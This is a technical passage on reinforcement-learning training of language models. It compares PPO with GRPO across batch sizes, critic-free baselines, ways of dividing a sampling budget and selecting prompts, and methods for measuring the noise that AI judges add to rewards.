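Most comparisons of PPO and GRPO use a single batch size, and that choice can determine which method does better. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size, the amount of bootstrapping and the task in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The two methods used the same loss but computed advantages differently. PPO used one response per prompt and a pretrained or task-specific critic with privileged information, while GRPO usually used 16 responses per prompt. The batch size $B$ counts responses, so GRPO covered fewer prompts than PPO at the same batch size.

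#### The direction of the gradient

Common optimizers, such as AdamW, largely ignore the overall size of the gradient, so Wei and colleagues compared directions. They measured how closely a gradient estimate points along the true gradient by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Their model predicts the average cosine from two numbers:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

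The alignment $c$ is the cosine between the estimator's average and the true gradient, so a biased direction lowers it. The gradient noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the estimate per response divided by the squared length of its average. In the earlier example with rewards of 10 and 11 and no baseline, $\nu$ is 441, which is the number of draws needed to reduce the typical error to the size of the gradient.

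Suppose a critic-based estimator has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 400, while a group-based one has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,600:

| Responses per update | Average cosine, critic | Average cosine, group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 1,733 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

The critic wins with small batches because it has less noise. As the batch grows, noise matters less, and the critic's bias keeps its cosine below 0.8. In general, the lines cross at

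$$B^* = \frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G - c_G^2\,\nu_P}{c_G^2 - c_P^2}$$

where $P$ stands for PPO and $G$ for GRPO. Less bootstrapping brings $c_P$ closer to $c_G$, which tends to move the crossover to larger batches or remove it.

Longer tasks should also affect whether a learned critic is worth using. For REINFORCE with rewards between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues prove that the variance is at most proportional to the number of actions. This upper bound does not guarantee that the variance grows with task length, and the proof does not cover PPO's or GRPO's advantages, so the prediction has to be checked against experiments.

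#### The crossover table

The control tasks used small networks and two standard simulations. In Pendulum, the policy swings up a pole, and in HalfCheetah, it makes a jointed runner move. Each episode lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions and ended in a single reward. Wei and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal tasks, Qwen3.5-4B ran commands on a computer for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, and hidden tests checked the result.

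The table shows the batch size at and above which GRPO led PPO, or tied with it after PPO had led at smaller batch sizes. A lead counts only if the difference exceeds twice its standard error. The columns are ordered from heavy to light bootstrapping.

| Task | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
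| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Level from 16,384 | PPO still leads |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO still leads | PPO still leads |
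| Mathematics | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Terminal tasks | Not tested | Level from 2,048 | Level from 2,048 |

As batches grew, GRPO usually overtook the version of PPO that bootstrapped most, but often only matched the others. In Pendulum, GRPO clearly needed larger batches to catch up when episodes were longer. In HalfCheetah, PPO with less bootstrapping was still ahead at the largest batch in three of the four comparisons with longer episodes. The comparison between mathematics and terminal tasks also suggests that longer episodes favour a critic, although those tasks also differ in starting model, data and training set-up.

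Wei and colleagues checked the explanation by measuring gradients in the control tasks, using about two million episodes to estimate each true gradient. The cosine model closely matched the measurements. In HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO, and a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes lengthened from 5 to 200 actions. There is no equivalent test for the language models, where responses can be slightly out of date and GRPO also divides by the standard deviation.

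Bootstrapping contributed little in the control tasks, where PPO with $\lambda = 1$ scored almost the same as PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ at every batch size. The critic was useful there for its baseline, which lets every response contribute without a group.

#### Results for language models

The next table gives average benchmark scores for the language models, in per cent:

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
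|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

Zero-variance groups help to explain GRPO's weakness at the smallest batch, where each update used two groups of two responses. The starting model solved about 15 per cent of similar problems, so at least 74 per cent of groups would have had equal rewards early in training. In more than half of the first updates, this would have been true of both groups, leaving no signal. A critic avoids this problem because a reward of 0 or 1 rarely equals the critic's prediction.

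The mathematics results average three training runs per setting, but each terminal result comes from a single run. The published margins of error for terminal tasks reflect repeated tests of the same trained model, so they exclude variation between training runs. PPO's lead of up to 5.9 points may therefore be partly chance, though chance alone is unlikely to explain it because PPO led in all four comparisons at the two smaller batch sizes. At a batch size of 2,048, the three methods were within 0.6 points of one another, and there are no results for larger batches to show whether GRPO would do better than the others.

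#### What the critic saves

On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update scored about as well as GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours, compared with GRPO's 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which the PPO runs shared. For a developer who needed only one run, including all the pretraining would bring the total to 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's. With 2,048 responses per update, GRPO matched PPO and used 18 to 29 per cent less compute.

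The cost of each response can shift this balance. Over 200 updates, the smaller PPO run generated 25,600 responses and the GRPO run 102,400. Programs scored all of them, and the estimate excludes the processor time of the simulated computers in which the commands ran. Having a live judge read each response would add four times as much to the cost of the GRPO run as to that of the PPO run. This favours a critic, as long as it can learn to predict the judge's scores about as well as it predicts test results.

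### Baselines without a critic network

A critic lets a run spread its responses over more prompts, and Choi and colleagues tested how much that helps by itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for 20 updates, either with one response per prompt or with eight responses per prompt and an eighth as many prompts, so the total number of responses was the same. Both runs used the same fixed baseline for each prompt, taken from recorded success rates, so only the allocation differed. Gradient variance was higher with eight responses per prompt at every update, and the gap was larger when the prompts covered several subjects. The variance measure was a proxy, calculated the same way for both runs from the Adam optimizer's running averages of the gradient and its square.

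POISE predicts the baseline from numbers that the policy already computes. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A linear formula predicts the policy's average reward on a prompt from hidden states at the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, along with measures of how uncertain the policy was about its tokens. POISE refits the formula during training, which adds negligible computation.

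Because the formula uses the finished response, applying it to the same response would leak information about that response into the baseline. POISE therefore samples two responses per prompt and predicts the baseline for each from the other. The prediction can lie between 0 and 1, whereas RLOO with two responses uses the other response's reward, which is either 0 or 1. If the policy solves a problem 70 per cent of the time, an accurate baseline of 0.7 gives an average squared advantage of 0.21. RLOO's baseline doubles that to 0.42.

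Choi and colleagues trained on problems from six subjects and averaged the results over 17 benchmarks, in per cent:

| Method | Responses per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| PPO with a full-size critic | 1 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

POISE beats PPO by less than a point on both models, so the stronger argument for it is that it works about as well without a second large network. In a separate experiment on mathematics alone, the full method scored 50.1 per cent. A version that used only the prompt's hidden states, and so needed just one response, scored 47.5. Predicting each baseline from the response's own hidden states, which causes the leak, lowered the score to 40.7.

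The formula's predictions also looked better than a critic's. On one set of mathematics problems, they had a correlation of 0.87 with the policy's measured success rates, against 0.68 for a separately trained critic. But that critic received only the prompt, and the formula's correlation fell to 0.57 when it used only the prompt's hidden states, so much of its accuracy comes from information about the attempt. POISE also gives all the tokens in a response the same advantage, so it replaces the critic's baseline but not its ability to assign credit to individual steps. Choi and colleagues leave open whether hidden states can predict a judge's graded scores, which are noisier.

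#### Sharing information across a batch

*BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one response per prompt during training and estimates each baseline from the rewards on other prompts. *REINFORCE++* already does this with a plain batch average, but *BASIS* starts with a separate estimate for each prompt.

Before training, the starting model answers every prompt several times, and a program scores the answers. BASIS then predicts how each prompt's success rate will change as the policy improves, using the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. For rewards of 0 and 1, the formula adds $1/\beta$ to the log-odds of the prompt's starting success rate. With $\beta = 1$, a success rate of 20 per cent becomes 40 per cent, and 50 per cent becomes 73 per cent. At each step, BASIS picks the $\beta$ that best fits the current rewards.

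The method then corrects these predictions $\hat V_i$ with the rest of the batch. For rewards of 0 and 1, its weighted average simplifies to

$$b_i = \hat V_i \times \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} R_j/(1-\hat V_j)}{\sum_{j \neq i} \hat V_j/(1-\hat V_j)}$$

If the other prompts do better than predicted, the fraction exceeds 1 and the baseline rises. The formula leaves out the response's own reward, but the choice of $\beta$ uses it, so the baseline still depends slightly on that reward. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing $\beta$ from the previous batch.

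On a partly trained 7-billion-weight model, BASIS had 69 per cent less squared error than the batch average when it estimated the policy's success rates. Its error was also lower than that of a group mean of eight responses. The training results were more mixed. Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with 512 responses per step, using GRPO and two related methods, GPG and GSPO. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in per cent:

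| Method | Group mean, 8 responses per prompt, 300 steps | Batch average, 1 response, 300 steps | BASIS, 1 response, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 43.1 | 47.3 |
| GPG | 49.2 | 46.3 | 48.3 |
| GSPO | 50.2 | 49.5 | 48.1 |

BASIS nearly matched the group mean's score in about half the training time, but scored lower than the simpler batch average under GSPO. It saved time by running half as many steps. Each step took about three minutes with either BASIS or the group mean, since both generated 512 responses. The other methods' scores after 150 steps would show how much of the saving is due to BASIS.

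The reported times also exclude the time spent generating the responses that BASIS needs before training. The dataset had 17,398 prompts, so even four stored responses per prompt would come to about 70,000, nearly as many as the 76,800 that BASIS generated during training. Developers can reuse the stored responses in later runs that start from the same model. With a live judge, however, they would also have to pay for the scores, and they would need new scores if they changed the judge's standard.

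## How should a sampling budget be divided?

Small groups usually make the best use of a small sampling budget. Larger groups become worthwhile as the budget grows, up to a limit that depends on the model and the problems. The budget $C$, counted in responses, is the product of three numbers:

$$C = P \times G \times M$$

$P$ is the number of prompts per update, $G$ the number of responses per prompt and $M$ the number of updates. A budget of 32,000 responses is enough for 250 updates with 32 prompts and 4 responses per prompt, 250 updates with 8 prompts and 16 responses per prompt, or 1,000 updates with 8 prompts and 4 responses per prompt.

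### What each number does to the noise

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* works out the average squared error of one update's gradient when the baseline is the mean reward of the other responses. It has roughly this form:

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{P} + \frac{V_{\text{response}}}{PG} + \frac{K}{PG^2}$$

$V_{\text{prompt}}$ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts. $V_{\text{response}}$ is the noise that sampling responses would add even with a perfect baseline, and $K$ reflects the error in estimating the baseline from the group. Adding prompts shrinks all three terms, but adding responses to the same prompts leaves the $V_{\text{prompt}}$ term unchanged.

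If the hardware fixes the number of responses per update at $N = PG$, the error becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(G\,V_{\text{prompt}} + V_{\text{response}} + \frac{K}{G}\right)$$

Small groups make the baseline noisy, while large groups allow too few prompts. The best group size is $G = \sqrt{K/V_{\text{prompt}}}$. If the three constants are 1, 20 and 64, the bracket equals 54 with groups of 2, 36 with groups of 8 and 54 with groups of 32. A larger $N$ reduces all these errors by the same factor, so 8 remains the best group size.

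This error is a squared distance, so the typical distance is its square root, and halving that distance takes four times as many responses. The earlier example needed 441 draws to bring the typical distance down to the size of the gradient. It would need 1,764 to bring it down to half that size.

Each additional update starts from an improved policy and uses fresh responses, and at a low learning rate the random errors of successive updates partly cancel. However, more updates do not make any single gradient more accurate.

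The paper extends its analysis to the final policy and concludes that the best group size depends only on the training data and the model's architecture, not on the budget or the number of updates. A large experimental study from the same year found that the best group size does depend on the budget.

### The IsoCompute experiments

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 hours on H200 graphics processors to find the best division at each budget. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on problems with right-or-wrong rewards. The main runs used the Qwen2.5 model and mathematics problems, with 32 to 1,024 prompts per update and groups of 8 to 2,048. The problems came in two sets, according to how often that model solved them before training:

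| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate before training | 30 to 60% | 0 to 6.25% |
| Training problems | About 6,000 | About 5,000 |
| Entropy bonus and KL penalty | Both | Neither |
| Effect of changing the group size on the result | 9.2% | 3.1% |
| Effect of changing the number of prompts | 1.9% | 2.2% |

#### Keeping the runs stable

Changing the batch size can destabilise a run, so Cheng and colleagues first looked for settings that worked at every size. Their rule for the learning rate $\eta$ is

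$$\eta = 10^{-6} \times \sqrt{\frac{PG}{1024}}$$

For a batch of 8,192 responses, this gives a learning rate of $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$. At that batch size, keeping the learning rate at $10^{-6}$ slowed training, and raising it in proportion to the batch size, to $8 \times 10^{-6}$, made training unstable.

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for varying its choice of tokens. On easy problems, the policy can quickly settle on one way of answering and stop exploring, so Cheng and colleagues used the bonus, along with a KL penalty to limit drift. On hard problems, the bonus could make entropy and response length explode as training pushed the policy toward rare successes. Training on hard problems went best without the bonus or the penalty, and the team recommends leaving both out for mixtures of easy and hard problems too.

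#### How the best group size changes

With 32 prompts per update, small groups improved fastest at first but soon levelled off, while larger groups kept improving. The best group size therefore rose with the budget up to a limit. That limit was about 512 on easy problems, where groups of 2,048 did no better. It was lower on hard problems, where groups of 512 ended up behind smaller ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that very large groups use too many samples on problems the policy still cannot solve, when more updates would help with those it could learn to solve.

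These limits do not apply directly to other runs. With only 500 training problems, the best group size stopped increasing at 256, and runs with groups of 512 overfitted. With the other two models, validation results on easy problems had levelled off or fallen by the time group size reached 128.

On easy problems, larger groups mainly made the policy more consistent, raising the share of problems it solved on all four attempts. On hard problems, they mainly raised the share it solved at least once in four. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a similar gain in the share of problems solved at least once, based on one run of 8,000 updates at each group size. Going from groups of 4 to groups of 16 took four times as many training responses but raised single-attempt accuracy only from 46.5 to 46.9 per cent. The share of problems solved at least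 once in 32 attempts rose more, from 73.2 to 75.1 per cent.

Cheng and colleagues also held the number of responses per update fixed. On easy problems, short runs did better with more prompts and long runs with larger groups, which contradicts the prediction that the number of updates doesn't matter. On hard problems, the best split moved back and forth as the runs got longer. They advise choosing the group size based on the budget, using the smallest number of prompts that keeps training stable, and using the rest of the budget for more updates.

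A simple theory would favour small groups and many updates instead. When a policy trains on a single problem, its distance from the best possible policy shrinks roughly as

$$\frac{A}{GM} + \frac{B}{M}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. Larger groups reduce only the first term, whereas more updates reduce both. Cheng and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the policy worse at another. At equal compute, groups of 8 left some easy problems almost never solved, although the model had solved each of them at least 30 per cent of the time before training. Groups of 128 spread the gains more evenly. This fits the explanation, but it does not establish that less interference is what made the larger groups better.

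### More training data or a sharper baseline?

A larger group gives a more accurate baseline, and it also gives the policy more responses to learn from. Cheng and colleagues separated these effects in runs with 128 prompts per update:

| Responses per prompt used for the baseline | Responses per prompt used for the update | Best validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Lower |
| 256 | 64, picked at random | About the same |
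| 256 | 256 | Highest |

Quadrupling the number of responses used to compute the baseline made almost no difference, so the large groups helped mainly by providing more training data. PPO, which doesn't use a group baseline, also did better on hard problems when trained with more responses per prompt.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to exploration, since 256 responses are more likely than 64 to include a rare success. But the run that trained on all 256 also averaged four times as many gradients per prompt, which halves the noise from sampling responses. The ablation does not separate these two benefits.

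It is also weak evidence about small groups. Using the mean reward of the other $G-1$ responses as the baseline, instead of a perfect baseline, increases the average squared advantage by a fraction $1/(G-1)$. The increase is 33 per cent in groups of 4, but only 1.6 per cent in groups of 64 and 0.4 per cent in groups of 256, so a more accurate baseline could have reduced the average very little in the larger groups.

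#### Groups of 4 that match groups of 32

Li and colleagues found that, with their Optimal Token Baseline, groups of 4 did about as well as groups of 32, which seems to conflict with the IsoCompute results. The range of group sizes may partly explain this, since baseline noise matters far more between 4 and 32 than between 64 and 256. The baselines also differ, as Cheng and colleagues averaged more rewards but did not weight them by gradient size.

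Stability is another likely reason, because most of Li and colleagues' runs with other baselines collapsed. A better baseline can make a much larger difference to a run that would otherwise collapse than to one that other settings already keep stable.

The learning rate may also have hurt the larger groups' results. Li and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ for all group sizes, with 128 prompts per update. The square-root rule would give about $0.7 \times 10^{-6}$ for groups of 4 and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for groups of 32, so the groups of 32 trained at about half the suggested rate. Running both baselines with groups of 4, 32 and 256, each at its own best learning rate, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

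### Avoiding zero-variance groups

Part of any sampling budget goes to groups whose responses all earn the same reward, and avoiding them by using larger groups takes many more samples. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on a pool of 37,970 mathematics problems. With prompts drawn uniformly, all responses earned the same reward in 62 per cent of groups of 4, 48 per cent of groups of 8, 37 per cent of groups of 16 and 31 per cent of groups of 32.

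Other remedies change which prompts the policy trains on. If $d(x)$ is the share of prompt $x$ in the original data and $q(x)$ its share after selection, the average update changes from

$$\sum_x d(x)\,u(x) \quad\text{to}\quad \sum_x q(x)\,u(x)$$

where $u(x)$ is the average update from that prompt. Selection can therefore change what training maximises, even when the reward stays the same.

#### Discarding groups after generation

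*DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which generates a group of answers for each prompt, discards the group if its answers are all right or all wrong, and continues with new prompts until the batch is full. This keeps the number of useful groups constant as the policy learns to solve more problems. On Qwen2.5-32B, adding dynamic sampling raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50 per cent, a larger gain than from any of the paper's other changes. It was the last of five additions, so the gain might have been different without the other four.

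*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that DAPO biases training towards problems of middling difficulty. It is true that very hard and very easy problems rarely survive the filter, but they would not have contributed anyway. If $m$ is the share of groups with mixed rewards and $g$ is the gradient from one group, then

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{m}$$

because every discarded group has a gradient of zero. Discarding makes the average update larger without changing its direction, much as if the batch had contained more prompts from the start. DAPO therefore has the same preference for middling problems as uniform sampling with groups of the same size. This would not hold exactly with a KL penalty or entropy bonus, but DAPO uses neither.

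*DAPO* argues that the extra generation need not take much longer, because the longest responses usually determine how long a step takes. This argument is weaker with a live judge, which has to score the discarded responses too. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of 8 did not improve accuracy, despite the extra computation. The training objective did rise, but removing groups that contribute zero can raise the average without any extra learning.

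#### Choosing prompts before generation

Filtering removes problems from the pool before training. Koyluoglu tested a filter that drops problems the starting model solves in either none or all of eight attempts, which left 18,454 problems. Filtering changes the objective permanently, because a problem that becomes solvable halfway through the run is not added back.

A curriculum adjusts the selection as the policy learns. Koyluoglu's version sorts the problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the starting model gets right. For each bin, it estimates the standard deviation of rewards within a group and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. To pick a prompt, it draws a random value from each bin's plausible range and takes a problem from the bin with the highest draw. This procedure, known as Thompson sampling, mostly picks bins with a high estimated standard deviation but occasionally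 tries uncertain ones, in case the policy has started to solve their problems.

If the curriculum picked problems in exact proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, it would cancel GRPO's division by the same quantity when groups are large, and training would again maximise the average success rate. Thompson sampling concentrates its picks much more, mostly on problems that the starting model solved three to five times out of eight.

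The next table compares the methods with 8 prompts and 8 responses per prompt over 250 updates. The second column groups the chosen prompts by how often the starting model solved them in eight attempts. For DAPO, it counts prompts before any are discarded. Accuracy before training was 37.54 per cent.

| Method | Never / 1–4 times / 5–8 times, % | Zero-variance groups in training, % | Responses generated per update | Accuracy, % |
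|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 34 / 34 / 32 | 46 | 64 | 40.24 |
| Filter | 0 / 68 / 32 | 18 | 64 | 41.22 |
| Fixed weights favouring harder problems | 0 / 86 / 14 | 19 | 64 | 41.57 |
| Thompson-sampled curriculum | 0 / 78 / 22 | 11 | 64 | 42.25 |
| DAPO | 34 / 33 / 33 | 0 | 137 | 42.51 |

DAPO and the curriculum were about equally accurate, but DAPO generated more than twice as many responses. Much of DAPO's lead over uniform sampling may come from those extra responses. Uniform sampling reached 41.43 per cent when it used 16 prompts (128 responses) per update instead of 8 prompts. The remaining gap of 1.1 points is not much larger than the variation between runs.

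The curriculum's count leaves out the 303,760 responses used to sort the problems, which is 19 times as many as a 250-update run with this batch uses. Developers can reuse the sorting for other runs from the same starting model, but for a single run, DAPO would need far fewer responses.

The curriculum's emphasis on problems the policy solved about half the time also affected what the policy learned. Averaged over ten ways of dividing the batch, the policy trained with the curriculum solved 15.1 per cent of test problems on all 16 attempts, compared with 14.2 per cent for the one trained with uniform sampling. The share solved at least once was about the same, at 75.0 per cent with the curriculum and 75.5 per cent with uniform sampling.

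#### Giving some prompts more responses

Another approach varies the group size. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) bases its allocation on the chance of at least one correct response, $1-(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the problem's success rate and $G$ is the number of responses. For a problem with a 5 per cent success rate, going from 8 to 32 responses raises that chance from 34 to 81 per cent. At a 50 per cent success rate, 8 responses give a chance of over 99 per cent.

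The success rate is unknown in advance, so *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from a small pilot. In the version with groups of 64, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 384 prompts. It then writes 48 more for each of up to 128 prompts with a pilot success rate between 12.5 and 75 per cent. Each update takes 12,288 responses, compared with 8,192 for GRPO and 24,576 for a version of DAPO that generates full groups for all 384 prompts.

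Pilot-Commit deliberately favours hard problems because they are likely to become more informative as the policy improves. A problem with a 10 per cent success rate passes the pilot about 49 per cent of the time, compared with only 7 per cent for a problem with a 90 per cent success rate. Pilot-Commit also discards some groups with mixed rewards, so it changes the average direction of the update in a way that DAPO does not. If all 16 pilot responses are correct, it removes the problem from later passes through the data. All 16 are correct on 19 per cent of visits to a problem the policy solves 90 per cent of the time.

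On mathematics, with models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights and groups of 64 or 128, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many responses as Pilot-Commit to reach the same accuracy. With groups of 16, it needed only 1.0 to 1.4 times as many, because Pilot-Commit's eight pilot responses per prompt took up more of the budget. DAPO sometimes failed to reach the target accuracy, and when it did reach it, it needed 2.3 to 4.0 times as many responses as Pilot-Commit. Koyluoglu's version of DAPO would have compared better, because it generated responses only until the batch was full.

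*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026) introduces VIGOR, which allocates responses over several rounds. It starts with a few responses to every prompt in the batch, then repeatedly gives more to the prompts whose rewards vary most, until it has used up the budget. VIGOR reached a target accuracy on mathematics with up to 2.3 times fewer responses than GRPO, and matched GRPO's final result on coding with about 1.5 times fewer.

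Whether extra responses give a prompt more influence depends on how the loss is averaged. If the loss averages over each prompt's responses before averaging over prompts, extra responses mainly reduce noise. If it averages over all responses at once, a prompt with 24 responses counts six times as much as a prompt with 4.

The choice of which responses to keep matters too. *Reinforce-Ada*, as Koyluoglu describes it, keeps sampling a prompt until it has enough right and wrong answers or reaches a cap, then trims the group to a balanced set. If the advantages come from a group that is half right and half wrong, the average update is proportional to

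$$\frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \nabla \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Training then maximises the log-odds of success, which gives very hard and very easy problems even more weight than GRPO does. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) replaces one wrong answer with a correct one from earlier in training when the policy fails a problem completely. This provides a signal where there was none, but the current policy may be unlikely to write that answer. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the change of objective explicit by using a target dataset to guide the choice of prompts.

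### Why comparisons of selection methods disagree

Koyluoglu's main experiment compared uniform sampling with the curriculum in ten batch shapes, at several learning rates and with two runs per setting, for a total of 168 runs. The table shows four of the shapes, with each method at its own best learning rate:

| Prompts × responses | Uniform sampling, % | Curriculum, % |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.95 | 39.59 |
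| 4 × 16 | 41.64 | 41.31 |
| 8 × 8 | 40.24 | 42.25 |
| 32 × 4 | 40.87 | 42.94 |

The curriculum did slightly worse than uniform sampling at 4 × 16 but two points better at 32 × 4, so a study that tested only one of these settings would have reached a different conclusion depending on which it chose. Uniform sampling needs large groups to get mixed rewards. The curriculum picks problems that are likely to produce mixed rewards, so it can use smaller groups and more prompts.

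The curriculum's lead also depended on the learning rate. It averaged 0.26 points in the shapes where both methods ran at $10^{-5}$ and 1.31 points where both ran at $2 \times 10^{-5}$. With each method at its best rate, the lead averaged 0.64 points over all ten shapes. In the 8 × 8 shape, the curriculum's best rate was eight times as high as the other method's.

The curriculum's gain in accuracy was predicted well by the variety of difficulty within each update (correlation 0.88), but not at all by the share of zero-variance groups the curriculum removed. When Koyluoglu deliberately increased the variety, however, accuracy improved much less than this correlation implied, so something else that varies with the batch shape probably matters too.

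All these runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Doubling the size of that set cut the curriculum's lead in the 8 × 8 shape from 2.01 to 0.48 points. The finding that rankings depend on the set-up is therefore more certain than any particular ranking. It applies equally to the other selection methods, which Koyluoglu compared only in the 8 × 8 shape.

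When a judge gives graded scores, prompts may differ less in reward spread, which leaves less to gain from selecting among them. Koyluoglu also trained a research agent whose reports a language model scored against rubrics. Only 1.1 per cent of groups had zero reward variance, and the reward spread was similar for most questions. An adapted curriculum scored 62.8 per cent after 1,280 responses, close to the 63.2 per cent that uniform sampling reached after 2,816. Each method had only one run, and training the curriculum for longer brought no further gain. With a noisy judge, choosing prompts by reward spread could also favour prompts whose scores vary at random.

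## How much noise does the judge add?

A judge often gives the same response a different score when grading it again. In *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), three judges each graded 100 fixed answers to finance and law questions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave 76 per cent of the answers the same total every time, Claude Opus 5 did so for 62 per cent and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash for 40 per cent. This noise matters more when the responses in a group are closer in quality. An error of one point does little harm when responses differ by five points, but it can outweigh a difference of half a point.

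### Separating real differences from noise

Let $m_i$ be the average score that a judge would give response $i$ over endless repeated calls. The score from a single call is $R_i = m_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the random error of that call. Across the responses to one prompt, the two sources of variance add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \sigma^2_{\text{comp}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$$

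Here $\sigma^2_{\text{comp}}$ is the variance of $m_i$ between responses, and $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$ is the variance of repeated scores for the same response. Training depends on differences in $m_i$ because they push the policy in the same direction every time. The judge's random errors push it in varying directions, and their effects cancel only over many updates.

One score per response cannot separate the two variances, since a wide spread may come from either. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a report on models built for legal, tax and news work, score a fixed set of responses several times each. They average the variance of each response's repeated scores to estimate $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$. They also work out $\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}$, the variance within a group when a single call scores each response, as happens in training. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is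 then

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{comp}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}} - 1$$

The subtraction matters. If a judge hands out scores at random, $\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}$ equals $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$, and the ratio comes out at zero, as it should.

Suppose a judge scores four explanations of photosynthesis twice:

| Response | First score | Second score | Average | Variance of the two scores |
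|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The judge's variance is 0.25, the average of the last column. The four average scores have a variance of 0.83, of which 0.125 comes from the judge, because averaging two calls halves its variance. That leaves 0.71 for the real differences, and an SNR of about 1.7. Four responses give only a rough estimate, which is why Chen and colleagues pool many prompts.

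They use the ratio to screen judge models, grading prompts, reasoning efforts and the number of criteria per call, and reject any combination in which noise dominates. They report that the ratio predicted whether a reward would rise during training, but they call it an imperfect diagnostic and do not try to maximise it. A judge that only counted words would have no random error and therefore an infinite SNR.

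### Accurate scores that barely differ

A scorer can rank every pair of responses correctly and still teach slowly. Razin and colleagues (2025) are the usual reference for this point. As Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, summarise their result, the variance of the reward governs how fast policy gradients learn. A standard inequality shows why. The gradient for a prompt is the average of $(R - V)\,s$, where $s$ is again the gradient of the log-probability, so

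$$\|\nabla J\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|s\|^2}$$

If the rewards hardly vary, the gradient must be small, even if their order is correct. In the example with rewards of 10 and 11, lowering B's reward from 11 to 10.01 keeps B ahead of A but cuts the gradient from 0.25 to 0.0025. Both scorers would get a perfect score on a test that counts correctly ordered pairs.

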